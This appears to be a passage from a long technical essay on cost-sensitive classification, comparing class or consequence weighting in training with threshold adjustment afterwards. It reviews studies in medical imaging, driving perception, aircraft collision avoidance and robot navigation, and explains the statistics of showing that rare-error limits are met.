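To find out, Autor and colleagues trained a 121-layer network on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or no finding. They also trained a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. In each experiment they chose one class and gave it 99 times the weight of any other. They trained one version of the model with these weights in its loss. They trained the other on ordinary cross-entropy, then multiplied its outputs by the weights and rescaled them,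 using the formula above. They repeated every comparison five times and scored both versions on the weighted loss, which the first version had been trained to minimize.

They also calculated "classification utility", which credits each correctly labelled image in proportion to the weight of its class. The table shows averages over the five runs.

| Class with 99 times the weight | Weighted loss: weights in training | Weighted loss: weights afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in classification utility |
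|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 6.96% | 5.82% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.22% | 2.25% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.49% | none |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.40% | none |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.10% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.94% |

Training without the weights gave the lower weighted loss in all six cases. In every case except infiltration, the worst of the five unweighted runs was better than the best of the five weighted runs. This is strong evidence that putting the costs into training made the predictions worse for these models and weights.

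It is much weaker evidence about harm, because the system's decisions are what affect patients, and two models with different probabilities can make the same decisions. The table's most striking figure, 27.3% for cats, is a reduction in a loss that was already tiny, and it came with a change in utility from 0.988 to 0.989. Cardiomegaly and infiltration showed no measurable gain in utility. Pneumonia had the only sizeable gain, but it appears in only about 0.3% of the X-rays, or roughly 55 images in the test set. A handful of those images could account for much of the difference.

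Most detectors of grave harms also have only two classes, such as armed and unarmed. Autor and colleagues report that in earlier work by three of them, which sorted X-rays only into pneumonia and not pneumonia, the effect was statistically significant but too small to matter much. They infer that weighting does more damage as the task gets more complex. That would fit the results so far, but nobody has varied the number of classes while holding everything else fixed.

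The explanation is also less certain than the finding. When a few examples have very large weights, they dominate the loss, and the model in effect learns from a smaller dataset. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. For about 64,000 training X-rays, of which 0.3% have a weight of 99, the effective size is around 3,500. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, of which the 5,000 cat images have a weight of 99, it is about 5,900. Losing that much information might make predictions worse even if incentives had no effect.

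Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical explanation and reject it because it predicts that an unweighted model would do better even without the later adjustment. The unweighted model's raw outputs had a higher weighted loss than the weighted model's. But that would happen however much the unweighted model had learned, because its raw outputs give 0.1 where an output of 0.92 would minimize the weighted loss, so the test doesn't seem to distinguish the two explanations. It does show that leaving the weights out of training is an improvement only if someone applies the costs afterwards.

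Elkan conjectured in 2001 that putting costs into training might make little difference compared with putting them into the decision. Autor and colleagues believe they are the first to show that training with costs can be counterproductive.

### Weights that fade during training

Researchers already had another reason to distrust weighted losses, because in large networks the weights may end up having no effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each. They tried class weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one animal to 256 to 1 in favour of the other, and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Early on, the weights strongly affected the share of test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relationship to that share.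 They saw the same pattern with a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning, and with image classification when they deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images.

Weights matter when a model can't avoid mistakes, because they determine which mistakes it makes. If a straight line can't separate two overlapping groups of points, a heavier weight on one group moves the line towards the other. But a modern network often has enough parameters to fit every training label, including the wrong ones, which leaves no training errors to trade off.

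The fading also follows from the shape of cross-entropy. Let m be the margin by which the model's raw score favours the correct answer. For large m, the loss on that example is about e^(−m). A weight of 256 makes it 256 × e^(−m), or about e^(−(m − 5.5)), so the weighted example counts the same as an unweighted one whose margin is 5.5 smaller. This difference is large when typical margins are around 5 but negligible when they are in the hundreds. Once a network fits all its training data, it can always reduce cross-entropy by scaling up its scores, so the margins keep growing. Earlier proofs for linear models had shown that the decision boundary then depends only on where the training points lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account of the effect for deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

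This would also explain which remedies worked for Byrd and Lipton. L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, keeps the margins from growing indefinitely, and it restored some of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't penalize large parameters and had no such effect. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, also helped, but Byrd and Lipton could not determine why. As they point out, relying on L2 regularization makes the moral weight of a miss depend on an apparently unrelated technical setting. Two teams that agree a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm could end up with detectors that weigh misses differently because they used different penalties.

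Removing examples of one class changed the network's decisions, even though applying the equivalent weights did not. But at a ratio of 99 to 1, an engineer would have to discard about 99% of the negatives, along with whatever the model could have learned from them.

Weights take time to lose their effect, so this doesn't happen in every system. Engineers normally fine-tune the language model in the experiment for three or four epochs, but its more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to fade. In the pneumonia experiment, both versions of the model reached their best results within ten epochs, and the weights were still working, since the weighted model beat the raw outputs of the unweighted one. The two failures are therefore distinct. A heavily weighted model may learn less well early in training, and the weights may stop mattering if training goes on long enough.

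A small replication on CIFAR-10, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached the same conclusion as Byrd and Lipton. To avoid the problem, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) replaces cross-entropy with a loss that falls as a power of the margin m, more slowly than an exponential. If the loss is 1/m, a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, and that matters just as much when m is 500 as when it is 5. With this kind of loss, weighting gave statistically significant gains over cross-entropy on imbalanced image data, and exaggerating the weights helped further. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes another alternative, importance tempering, which its inventors report to be effective in networks of this kind. Fading is thus a property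 of cross-entropy and long training, and engineers can avoid it. But these remedies only ensure that the weights affect the model, and the effect can still be that it learns less.

### When the model is too simple for a threshold to fix

The best case for putting costs into training is when the model is misspecified, meaning it can't represent the true probabilities. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved that if a family of models includes the true probabilities, then ordinary training followed by a threshold gives the lowest possible cost once there is enough data, whatever the cost ratio. If the family does not include them, the best model in it depends on the ratio, and moving the threshold of a single model is not enough.

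*Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) gives an example in which each case has two measurements. The first averages +s for positives and −s for negatives, with random scatter of size s, and the second is s itself. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best rule is to report a case whenever the first measurement is above zero, whatever the value of s. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is about −0.8 × s, which is −0.8 when s = 1 and −0.08 when s = 0.1.

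Both rules are straight lines on a graph of the two measurements, so a linear model can represent either. But a linear model trained with equal costs gives no weight to s, because information about how unreliable the first measurement is doesn't help when costs are equal. Changing the threshold afterwards moves the cut-off by the same amount for every case, while the right correction depends on s.

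With 500 training examples and misses five times as bad, ordinary training gave an average cost of 0.412 in this example. Searching for the best threshold reduced it to 0.395, and weighted cross-entropy to 0.364. A loss built directly from the cost matrix, which aims at the right decision without estimating probabilities, did best at 0.353. On the German loan data, whose flawed cost matrix Elkan had criticized, the costs in the same order were 0.796, 0.685, 0.627 and 0.625. The threshold search achieved about two-thirds of the best method's improvement over ordinary training there, compared with less than a third in the artificial example.

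Finocchiaro and colleagues' results were less clear on two three-class tasks. Searching for thresholds led to a higher cost than doing nothing, possibly because searching over several thresholds at once is harder. Weighted cross-entropy did about as well as ordinary training on one task and slightly worse on the other.

Dmochowski and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 past loan applicants at a German bank, using the estimated profit or loss on each loan as the cost. A linear model with an adjusted threshold earned an average of 3.0 Deutsche Marks per applicant, while one weighted during training earned 19.8. These averages are very uncertain, with standard errors of 18.1 and 14.7 marks, but weighting's advantage was significant at the 1% level when the models were compared applicant by applicant.

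This argument is weaker for larger models. When Finocchiaro and colleagues replaced the linear model with a four-layer network, the gap narrowed, though the loss built from the cost matrix was still the best or close to it. They suggest that the argument matters most when the model must be small, as on cheap devices with little computing power. It would apply more to a simple risk score or a detector inside a battery-powered camera than to a large vision network.

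Even with a simple model, weighting requires enough examples of the costly class. Dmochowski and colleagues warn that a model is likely to overfit if only a few examples have large weights, meaning it learns the peculiarities of those few and does badly on new ones. The useful sample size is then closer to the number of costly examples than to the size of the dataset. On simulated data with ten training examples, no method could reliably find the best boundary. Grave errors are often rare, so this warning applies to many of the systems for which weighting seems most attractive.

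### Costs that differ between examples

Class weights treat every miss alike. A natural refinement is to give each training example its own weight, and the most direct version for safety would be to weight it by the danger that an error would cause. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, study a different kind of individual cost, based on how clear-cut each case is. If ten annotators all agree that a comment is toxic, getting it wrong is a plain failure, whereas if they divide six to four, either answer is defensible. Their formula sets the cost at the size of

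log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)),

which is 2.40 for a vote of ten to nil and 0.34 for six to four. An error on the unanimous case therefore counts about seven times as much. For blood pressure, they used the distance from the threshold for hypertension instead.

One way to score a classifier is to divide the total cost of its errors by the cost of getting every case wrong. One model misclassified 5.3% of online comments but incurred only 1.8% of the possible cost, because most of its errors were on comments that had also divided the annotators.

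Using the same costs in training made much less difference. The table shows the share of the possible cost that the models incurred after ordinary training and after training with each example's loss multiplied by its cost.

| Task | Ordinary training | Cost-weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1.76% | 1.79% |
| High blood pressure | 14.83% | 14.46% |
| Injured turkeys in barn images | 4.16% | 3.55% |
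| Wild or cultivated plants | 10.39% | 11.08% |
| Artificial data | 0.50% | 0.40% |

Kang and Mussmann also tried other methods, including resampling the data, training only on the clearest examples, and predicting the cost directly. None did consistently better than ordinary training on the real datasets. Focal loss, a popular method that gives less weight to examples that are already easy for the model, did very badly. At its stronger settings, the models incurred 82% to 97% of the possible cost on the real data, because the easy examples had the highest costs.

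Kang and Mussmann suggest that training with costs helps to the extent that the model can predict the costs from the input. It helped on the artificial data, where the costs were almost entirely predictable. On the plant images, it hurt when only a final linear layer was trained but helped when the whole network was trained, reducing the cost from 9.34% to 8.77%. They think the full network may have learned features that predict the costs. The argument from misspecification would instead lead one to expect the simpler model to benefit. However, the differences are under one percentage point, and the costs for the plant images came from an AI model's confidence ratings, so this is weak evidence for either view.

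Theory also suggests that such weights will help little. If the weight depends only on the input, it multiplies the harms of a false positive and a false negative on that input by the same number. As Elkan showed, this leaves the threshold unchanged, so a model with enough data and flexibility would make the same decisions with or without the weights. They can help only when the model or the data is limited, by making training prioritise the cases that matter more.

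The larger moral problem is that the clarity of a case doesn't determine how grave an error would be. Annotators may disagree about whether a dark shape at the roadside is a person, but if it is, hitting it is no less serious. Kang and Mussmann recognize a related danger, that annotators may find cases ambiguous because the cases involve groups poorly represented among the annotators. A score based on agreement would then count errors against those groups as minor. Kang and Mussmann recommend checking whether low agreement is concentrated in particular groups before using agreement to measure cost.

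### Costs that nobody is sure of

So far the cost ratio has been a known number, but surveys and expert judgments usually give a wide range. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) builds this uncertainty into training by deriving losses from probability distributions over the costs.

With two classes, the idea works as follows. Scale the costs so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, which makes c the optimal threshold. Let f(c) say how much weight each possible threshold should get. The system misses a positive case with score p whenever the threshold turns out to be above p, so the average cost of that case is

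∫ (1 − c) f(c) dc, taken from p to 1.

If all thresholds get equal weight, this comes to (1 − p)² / 2, which is half the squared error. If f(c) is 1 / (c(1 − c)), which is greatest near zero and one, it comes to −log p, which is cross-entropy. Even training without cost weights therefore amounts to averaging over many possible cost ratios, with particular emphasis on the extreme ones. That may be one reason an unweighted model is a reasonable starting point for a threshold as low as 0.01.

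Komisarenko and Kull report that losses from this family, using Beta distributions, reduced the cost of errors more than cross-entropy and focal loss did. Komisarenko's doctoral thesis, *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026), compares 63 losses on 99 measures of cost, each representing a different belief about the cost ratio. The most consistently successful loss, Beta(25,25), was among the best ten on 53% of the measures.

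That loss corresponds to a belief that the two errors are about equally bad, with thresholds clustered around 0.5. It still did well on many measures that assumed unequal costs, and Komisarenko and Kull found that Beta losses also improved plain accuracy. So their success seems to come at least partly from better training in general, rather than from matching the loss to the costs. But on a set of pneumonia images, when the measure assumed that one error was around nine times as bad as the other, Beta(25,25) did 3% worse than the best standard loss.

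Even with a distribution over costs, a system in use still needs a single threshold. The usual way to choose it is to minimize expected cost, using the average cost of each error. With moral costs, the result can depend on the unit in which the costs are measured. Suppose a miss is equally likely to be 10 times or 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm always costs 1, a miss costs 505 on average, and the threshold is about 0.2%. If instead a miss always costs 1, a false alarm costs 0.0505 on average, and the threshold is 4.8%. Scaling the two costs to add up to one, as in the derivation above, gives 4.6%. The beliefs about the ratio are the same in all three cases, but the first threshold is less than a twentieth of either of the others.

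The problem doesn't arise for money, because euros are a common unit across all the possibilities. Harms have no such unit, so someone has to decide which error's cost to hold fixed. Someone who is sure how bad a needless search is, but unsure how bad a missed gun is, has a reason to use the first method. Someone who is sure only of the ratio has no obvious reason to prefer any of the methods. A designer who builds a loss from a distribution has made this choice, perhaps without noticing.

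### When each policy wins

For a large network with plenty of data, the better default is to train without cost weights, check that the probabilities are calibrated near the intended threshold, and apply the costs through that threshold. The case for this approach is stronger if there are many classes or people dispute the costs. People can change a threshold in seconds, whereas changing the cost weights means retraining the network.

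Weighting errors by cost during training works better than adjusting the threshold afterwards when the model must be small, the cost ratio is settled, the best boundary at that ratio differs in shape from the best boundary at equal costs, and there are enough examples that would be costly to misclassify. Under these conditions, adjusting the threshold cannot make up for what the model did not learn in training.

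If a large network must have class weights in its loss, stopping training early or using L2 regularization can keep their effect from fading. The engineer should then measure how strongly the finished model favours the more heavily weighted class, because this can't be inferred from the weights alone.

An engineer can usually settle the question by training both versions and comparing them. For the comparison to be fair, each version needs the right threshold, which means correcting the weighted model's outputs for the weighting and recalibrating both versions if necessary. The engineer can then add up the cost of each version's errors on data that neither has seen. Autor and colleagues trained each version five times, which guards against a lucky start but not against a small test set. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm and the test data contain 55 positives, one extra miss outweighs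 98 fewer false alarms, so the choice between versions may depend on one or two images.

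## Does weighting each example by its consequences work in perception systems?

The detector in a self-driving car draws boxes around objects and gives each a label and a score. A pedestrian stepping into the car's path and one far behind it both have the label "pedestrian", so a class weight penalizes missing either one equally. An engineer could raise that weight until the detector almost never missed the person in front, but the detector would then report many more doubtful shapes as pedestrians in places where the car isn't going.

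Consequence weighting multiplies the loss for each training example by the harm an error on it would do. The weights that Kang and Mussmann tested raised the penalty for both kinds of error on a case by the same factor, which in theory leaves the decision unchanged. Weighting only the pedestrians, and not the background, does change it. If pedestrians have a weight of w, a model that learned perfectly would report a shape as a pedestrian once the true probability that it was one passed 1 / (1 + w). If w is 20 in front of the car and 1 elsewhere, the threshold is about 5% in front and 50% elsewhere.

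An engineer could set those two thresholds without changing the training, by accepting lower scores for boxes close to the car. A fair test would therefore compare consequence weighting with ordinary training plus a threshold that varies with danger, with both systems producing the same number of false alarms. Most studies compare consequence weighting with ordinary training alone.

### Pedestrians close to the car

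Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, gave every pedestrian in the training data a criticality score between 0 and 1. They first worked out all the places that the car and the pedestrian could reach over the next few seconds. The earliest moment at which those areas overlap is the time to collision, t, in the worst case. A slow car can't reach much, so this measure may treat someone standing right beside it as safe. They therefore also used the distance d. Each quantity has a limit beyond which it adds nothing to the score:

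κ_c = 1 − t² / t_max², κ_d = 1 − d² / d_max², κ = (2κ_c + κ_d) / 3.

A pedestrian halfway to both limits has a criticality κ of 0.75.

The score then enters the focal loss, which plays down easy examples. For a pedestrian to whom the detector gives probability p, the ordinary focal loss is −α(1 − p)² log p, where α is a constant. The safety-adapted version is

−α(1 − p)^(2 − κ) log p.

This method multiplies the focal loss by (1 − p)^(−κ). For a pedestrian of the highest criticality, the multiplier is 10 when p is 0.9, 2 when p is 0.5, and only 1.1 when p is 0.1. The extra weight goes mainly to endangered pedestrians the detector already detects, and very little goes to those it misses. The method largely restores the influence that focal loss took away from easy examples, rather than weighting each miss by its harm.

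Lyssenko and colleagues trained two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They counted a pedestrian as critical if the person was within 20 metres and a collision was possible within 1.7 seconds, roughly the braking time at 30 miles per hour. Only 159 pedestrians in the validation data, about 2%, were critical. The table gives the share of pedestrians that each version found and its precision, the share of its detections that were correct.

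| Detector and loss | Critical found | Non-critical found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ordinary focal loss | 88.1% | 44.1% | 78.2% |
| RetinaNet, exponent 1 for everyone | 89.9% | 41.1% | 83.0% |
| RetinaNet, safety-adapted | 90.6% | 43.3% | 77.8% |
| FCOS, ordinary focal loss | 91.8% | 64.9% | 31.6% |
| FCOS, exponent 1 for everyone | 83.0% | 53.5% | 32.0% |
| FCOS, safety-adapted | 95.0% | 64.4% | 32.2% |

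With the weighting, RetinaNet found four more critical pedestrians and FCOS found five more. RetinaNet gained three of those four extra detections when the lower exponent was used for every pedestrian. The published figures have no error bars, and a second training run could easily change results this small.

The non-critical group is at least twenty times as large as the critical group, so its small declines amount to at least 27 more misses for RetinaNet and 17 for FCOS. That may be a good trade, since these people were in no immediate danger. The trade is also uncertain, because the paper's two results tables give different non-critical figures for the same safety-adapted RetinaNet, 43.3% and 49.2%.

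Precision hardly changed, which suggests that the detectors were not just reporting more of everything. But Lyssenko and colleagues could not calculate precision separately for the critical zone, because a false detection has no real position on the road. This loss seems most likely to add false alarms directly in front of the car, where they cause needless braking, and the overall figure could hide such an increase. When they used distance alone to measure criticality, both detectors found just as many critical pedestrians, but precision fell to 72.1% for RetinaNet and 29.1% for FCOS.

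They did not test a lower threshold as an alternative. Using exponent 1 for everyone differs from lowering the threshold because it changes how the detector learns.

### Aircraft on a collision course

Criticality is highest when a collision is about to happen, but by then detection may come too late to help. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* by calculating how much a detection would change what happens next.

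Their application was an aircraft that uses a camera to look for other aircraft and climbs or descends to avoid them. The state s includes the difference in altitude between the two aircraft and the time until they lose horizontal separation. The error ε is 1 if the camera system misses the other aircraft and 0 if it detects it. Let Z(s, ε) be the total future cost of making error ε in state s, given how the controller will respond and how often the system is likely to err later. The risk function is

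ρ_α(s, ε) = CVaR_α[Z(s, ε)].

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average cost over the worst outcomes. With α = 0 it is the average over all outcomes, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the cost of the worst outcome. Here the cost was 150 minus the vertical separation in metres at the moment the aircraft lost horizontal separation. Corso and colleagues calculated the risk by working backwards from that moment through the possible states.

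The weight of a state is the difference that an error makes:

w(s) = ρ_α(s, 1) − ρ_α(s, 0).

If the aircraft will collide whatever the controller does, both terms are high and the weight is close to zero. The weight is greatest when there is just enough time left to avoid the collision. By this standard, Lyssenko and colleagues' formula gives too much weight to a pedestrian the car can no longer avoid, although late braking can still make the impact less severe.

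Too much pessimism makes the method less effective. In a simpler test that used a camera to help balance a pendulum, the best setting of α kept it upright for an average of 492 out of 500 steps, compared with 391 for the most pessimistic setting and 234 for ordinary training. If the calculation assumes that everything will go wrong later, an accurate observation now appears to make no difference to the outcome, so training gives little weight to accuracy.

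Corso and colleagues added the risk to the training loss, so that greater confidence in a detection reduced the loss in proportion to w(s). They also used w(s) to decide which simulated images to generate, so that the 10,000 training images contained more of the situations in which detection mattered.

The tests used 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft took action. A near mid-air collision meant passing within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally. Over three training runs, changing the loss reduced these events slightly, while changing the training images reduced them by 33%. Doing both reduced them by 37%.

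Heavy weights make a model rely on fewer examples, as described in the previous section. Generating new images of risky situations avoids this problem, which may be why it worked much better. But it requires a simulator that can produce them, because nobody can safely take thousands of real photographs of aircraft about to collide.

Corso and colleagues acknowledge that a system could become safer just by reporting aircraft more often, so they tested detection on 1,000 separate images. The baseline found 38% of the aircraft with a precision of 78%, and the system with both changes found 39% with a precision of 79%. The improvement therefore seems to come from detecting aircraft at more useful moments. This is the best evidence in these studies that consequence weighting does more than lower the detection threshold. But they did not run the encounters using the baseline with a lower threshold,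 so we don't know how many collisions that would have prevented or what drawbacks it would have had.

The effect on false alarms is also mostly unmeasured. The risk function gives them no penalty, on the grounds that they affect efficiency but not collisions. Every test encounter involved a real threat, so the simulation could not count needless manoeuvres in an empty sky.

### A robot that predicts its own failures

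More recent work shows the problem of false alarms more clearly. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, trained models to predict whether a simulated robot would stray from its path, pass too close to an obstacle, or collide within the next five seconds. These failures were assigned costs (c) of 1, 5, and 25, respectively. The version with fixed weights gives each example a weight of 1 + 2c, so passing too close to an obstacle counts 11 times as much as a safe moment.

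An adaptive version increases the weight with the robot's speed V, the uncertainty of its sensors U and its closeness to an obstacle P, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

weight = 1 + 1.5(1 + U + 2P) × c(1 + 0.5V + U + 1.5P).

Before rescaling, the weight of a near miss ranges from 8.5 in the mildest conditions to 121 in the worst. The table shows results for logistic regression, a simple linear model, on 2,000 simulated journeys. No journey included a collision, so the severe failures were all near misses.

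| Method | Severe failures predicted | False-positive rate | Cost of missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced classes | 85.1% | 14.3% | 1,940 |
| Moved threshold | 91.8% | 23.7% | 1,044 |
| Fixed weights | 98.5% | 33.3% | 313 |
| Adaptive weights | 99.8% | 49.9% | 82 |

Ferzana did compare the weighted models with an ordinary model whose threshold had been moved, but not at the same false-positive rate. The ordinary model caught fewer severe failures and raised fewer false alarms, so the table doesn't show which method is better. Ferzana then set the fixed and adaptive versions to the same false-positive rate of about 33%, using separate journeys to choose the thresholds. The fixed version predicted 98.4% of severe failures and the adaptive one 98.6%. Ferzana acknowledges that almost all of the adaptive version's apparent advantage had come from raising more alarms. This second test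 did not include the ordinary model with the moved threshold.

Choosing a better model did more than either set of weights. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had a missed cost of only 24 without any weighting for severity, and 98.2% of its alarms were correct.

A second simulation, with a less cautious controller, did produce collisions. The share of collisions predicted rose from 85.0% with balanced classes to 96.6% with fixed weights and 98.4% with adaptive weights. The false-positive rate, the share of safe moments that triggered an alarm, also rose, from 23.5% to 41.3% and then to 79.9%.

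Ferzana never assigns a cost to a false alarm, but the results imply a break-even cost. Going from fixed to adaptive weights added nearly 20,000 false alarms across about 51,000 safe moments and prevented about 5,500 units of missed cost, on the scale where straying from the path costs 1. The change is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs less than about 0.28 units. For the earlier step, from balanced classes to fixed weights, the limit is about 0.79 units. Ferzana considers the fixed weights more practical for most uses.

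### Fatal confusions in medical images

In medicine, the harm depends on which wrong answer the model gives. Confusing one harmless mole with another is a minor error, while calling a melanoma harmless may be fatal. In *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) multiply the loss for each image by 20 if the model currently calls a malignant case benign, by 5 if it calls a benign case malignant, and by 1 otherwise. A class weight, by contrast, depends only on the correct class, so it would be the same for every melanoma, whatever the model had called it.

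On a standard set of skin images, a network trained with focal loss missed 121 malignant cases, or 39.4%. The new loss reduced this to 56, or 18.2%, but raised false alarms from 176 to 252. That is 65 fewer missed cancers for 76 more false alarms, a good trade under any of the weightings for cancer screening discussed earlier. Accuracy across all seven types of lesion fell from 80.9% to 76.1%.

Other results were less favourable. On prostate tissue, a vision transformer's rate of missed cancers fell from 10.7% to 0.8%, but its accuracy fell from 71.1% to 57.8%. On the skin images, reducing the penalty for false alarms from 5 to 1 cut the rate of missed cancers to 3.6%, but Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates conclude that the model had learned to call most images malignant.

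They compared their loss with class weighting on the skin images, where the class-weighted model missed 25.7% of cancers. However, those class weights were based on each lesion's rarity, not its danger, so the comparison doesn't show that a loss based on confusions beats a class weight based on harm. They also didn't try the simplest alternative, adding up the ordinary model's probabilities for the malignant classes and reporting a possible cancer whenever the total passes a low threshold.

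The loss may also make it harder to choose a different threshold later. In a version with only two classes, the multiplier changes abruptly when the model's score for cancer crosses 0.5. Training pushes scores below 0.5 up whenever the true probability of cancer is more than 1 in 21, and pushes scores above 0.5 down whenever it is less than 5 in 6. Patients with a 10% chance of cancer and patients with an 80% chance would therefore both end up with scores near 0.5, and no later threshold could reliably separate the two groups.

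### Do these results conflict with the case against class weighting?

Autor and colleagues found that using class weights during training gave worse predictions than applying the same weights afterwards. The successes above don't contradict this, because most of them are improvements over models that weren't adjusted for costs. A detector trained with consequence weights could beat an unadjusted detector and still lose to one adjusted after training.

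The closest thing to the missing test comes from outside perception. In *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues used nine real datasets in which the cost of an error varied from case to case. They compared putting each case's costs into the training loss with using them to set a separate threshold for each case. Setting thresholds generally reduced costs more than weighted training did, and more than combining the two. This is a good reason to expect that some of the gains from weighting in cars, robots and medicine would shrink if it were compared with case-by-case thresholds.

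Adjusting the decision threshold instead of weighting the training examples requires a system to know, at the time of the decision, how serious an error would be. A bank knows the size of a payment, but a car may have to estimate a pedestrian's distance and speed from the same poor image that made the person hard to detect. Weighted training can use accurate measurements that people have added to the data, so it could work better when the danger is hard to judge on the road. Nobody has shown that it does, but the comparison would be simple to run. An engineer could lower an ordinary detector's threshold for boxes that appear close to the car until it produced as many false alarms in that area as the weighted detector. The difference in missed pedestrians would then show what the weighted training had added. With only 159 critical pedestrians, the comparison would also need more data or many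 repeated runs.

A threshold also can't correct a box that is in the wrong place. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car, because a box that starts too far away may lead the car to drive too close. If an object's centre is 10 metres away and its nearest edge is 8, their stronger setting gives that edge (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4, times the weight of the centre. They added this weighting to SparseDrive, a model that both detects objects and plans the car's route. Averaged over ten training runs, its collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while its general detection score fell from 52.4% to 51.5%.

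These weights are centred on the car, which raises a separate moral question about whose danger they measure. On safety grounds, though, box placement is a stronger reason to change the training than missed detections are, because no choice of threshold could have moved the boxes. Liao and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of shifting every finished box slightly towards the car.

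## Can an error too rare to observe be kept below a limit?

An error limit caps the rate of one kind of error, such as a rule that a scanner may miss at most one gun in 1,000. It appeals to people who can't agree on a cost ratio, or who object to putting a price on a death. But a limit is of little use unless someone can show that the system meets it, and that takes a lot of data when the error is rare.

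### The 3/n rule

Suppose a tester shows a detector n positive cases and the detector catches every one. If its true miss rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n. After 300 positives without a miss, the miss rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 positives without a miss, or about 4,700 if the detector misses one of them.

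Only positives count towards n. If one case in 10,000 is positive, a tester would have to label about 30 million ordinary cases to find enough of them.

The rule is standard in drug safety, where a trial with no cases of a given side effect doesn't rule out that the drug can cause it. It also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If only 300 of 3,000 positives are children and the classifier misses none of them, its miss rate for children could still be 1%. Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If none of 520 test prompts draws a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers could still be 0.57%.

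The cases must also be independent. A thousand video frames of one pedestrian are much closer to one test than to a thousand. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, faced this problem with laser-based car detectors and two public driving datasets. Their limits applied to false detections rather than misses, but the statistics are similar. When they counted recorded sequences instead of frames, neither dataset had enough sequences to show that a detector met any of their target limits.

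If an engineer sets the threshold so that the observed error rate just meets the limit, the true error rate will exceed it about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using 1,000 simulated datasets and a 5% limit. They keep some examples out of training and use them to choose a stricter threshold that has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. With 1,000 held-out positives and a 5% limit on misses, the observed miss rate has to be about 3.8%. With fewer than 59 held-out positives, the method can't provide a threshold.

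They also tried to forecast state-led mass killings from 6,365 observations, only 60 of which preceded a mass killing. Setting aside half of those 60 leaves 30, too few to support a miss limit below 9.5% with 95% confidence. Tong and colleagues suggested a limit of 20%, with 90% confidence, for political scientists who could accept a false-positive rate of up to 40%.

### What staged positives can show

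An engineer who can't find 3,000 real positives may be able to make artificial ones, by sending actors past a scanner with replica guns or by adding fog to photographs. These examples help only as far as they resemble real ones. Suppose 2% of real guns are of a kind nobody thought to stage, and the detector misses all of them. It could detect all 3,000 staged guns, giving an upper bound of 0.1% on its miss rate, while its real miss rate was at least 2%. Staging another 30,000 guns of the same kinds would lower the bound without making it more accurate.

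Fog is an example. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, note that a widely used method of adding fog to street scenes produces only uniform daytime fog. The collections of real images they describe are small. One has 101 images, and another has 1,027 divided among fog, rain, snow and sand.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for staged examples that include the right kinds of case in the wrong proportions, but they cannot correct for a kind of case that is missing entirely. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the chance that the next case will reveal a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. The bound remains valid even if developers check it after every test and stop when it is low enough. The method also works when the mix of test tasks differs from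 the mix in use, provided the developers know how the two differ.

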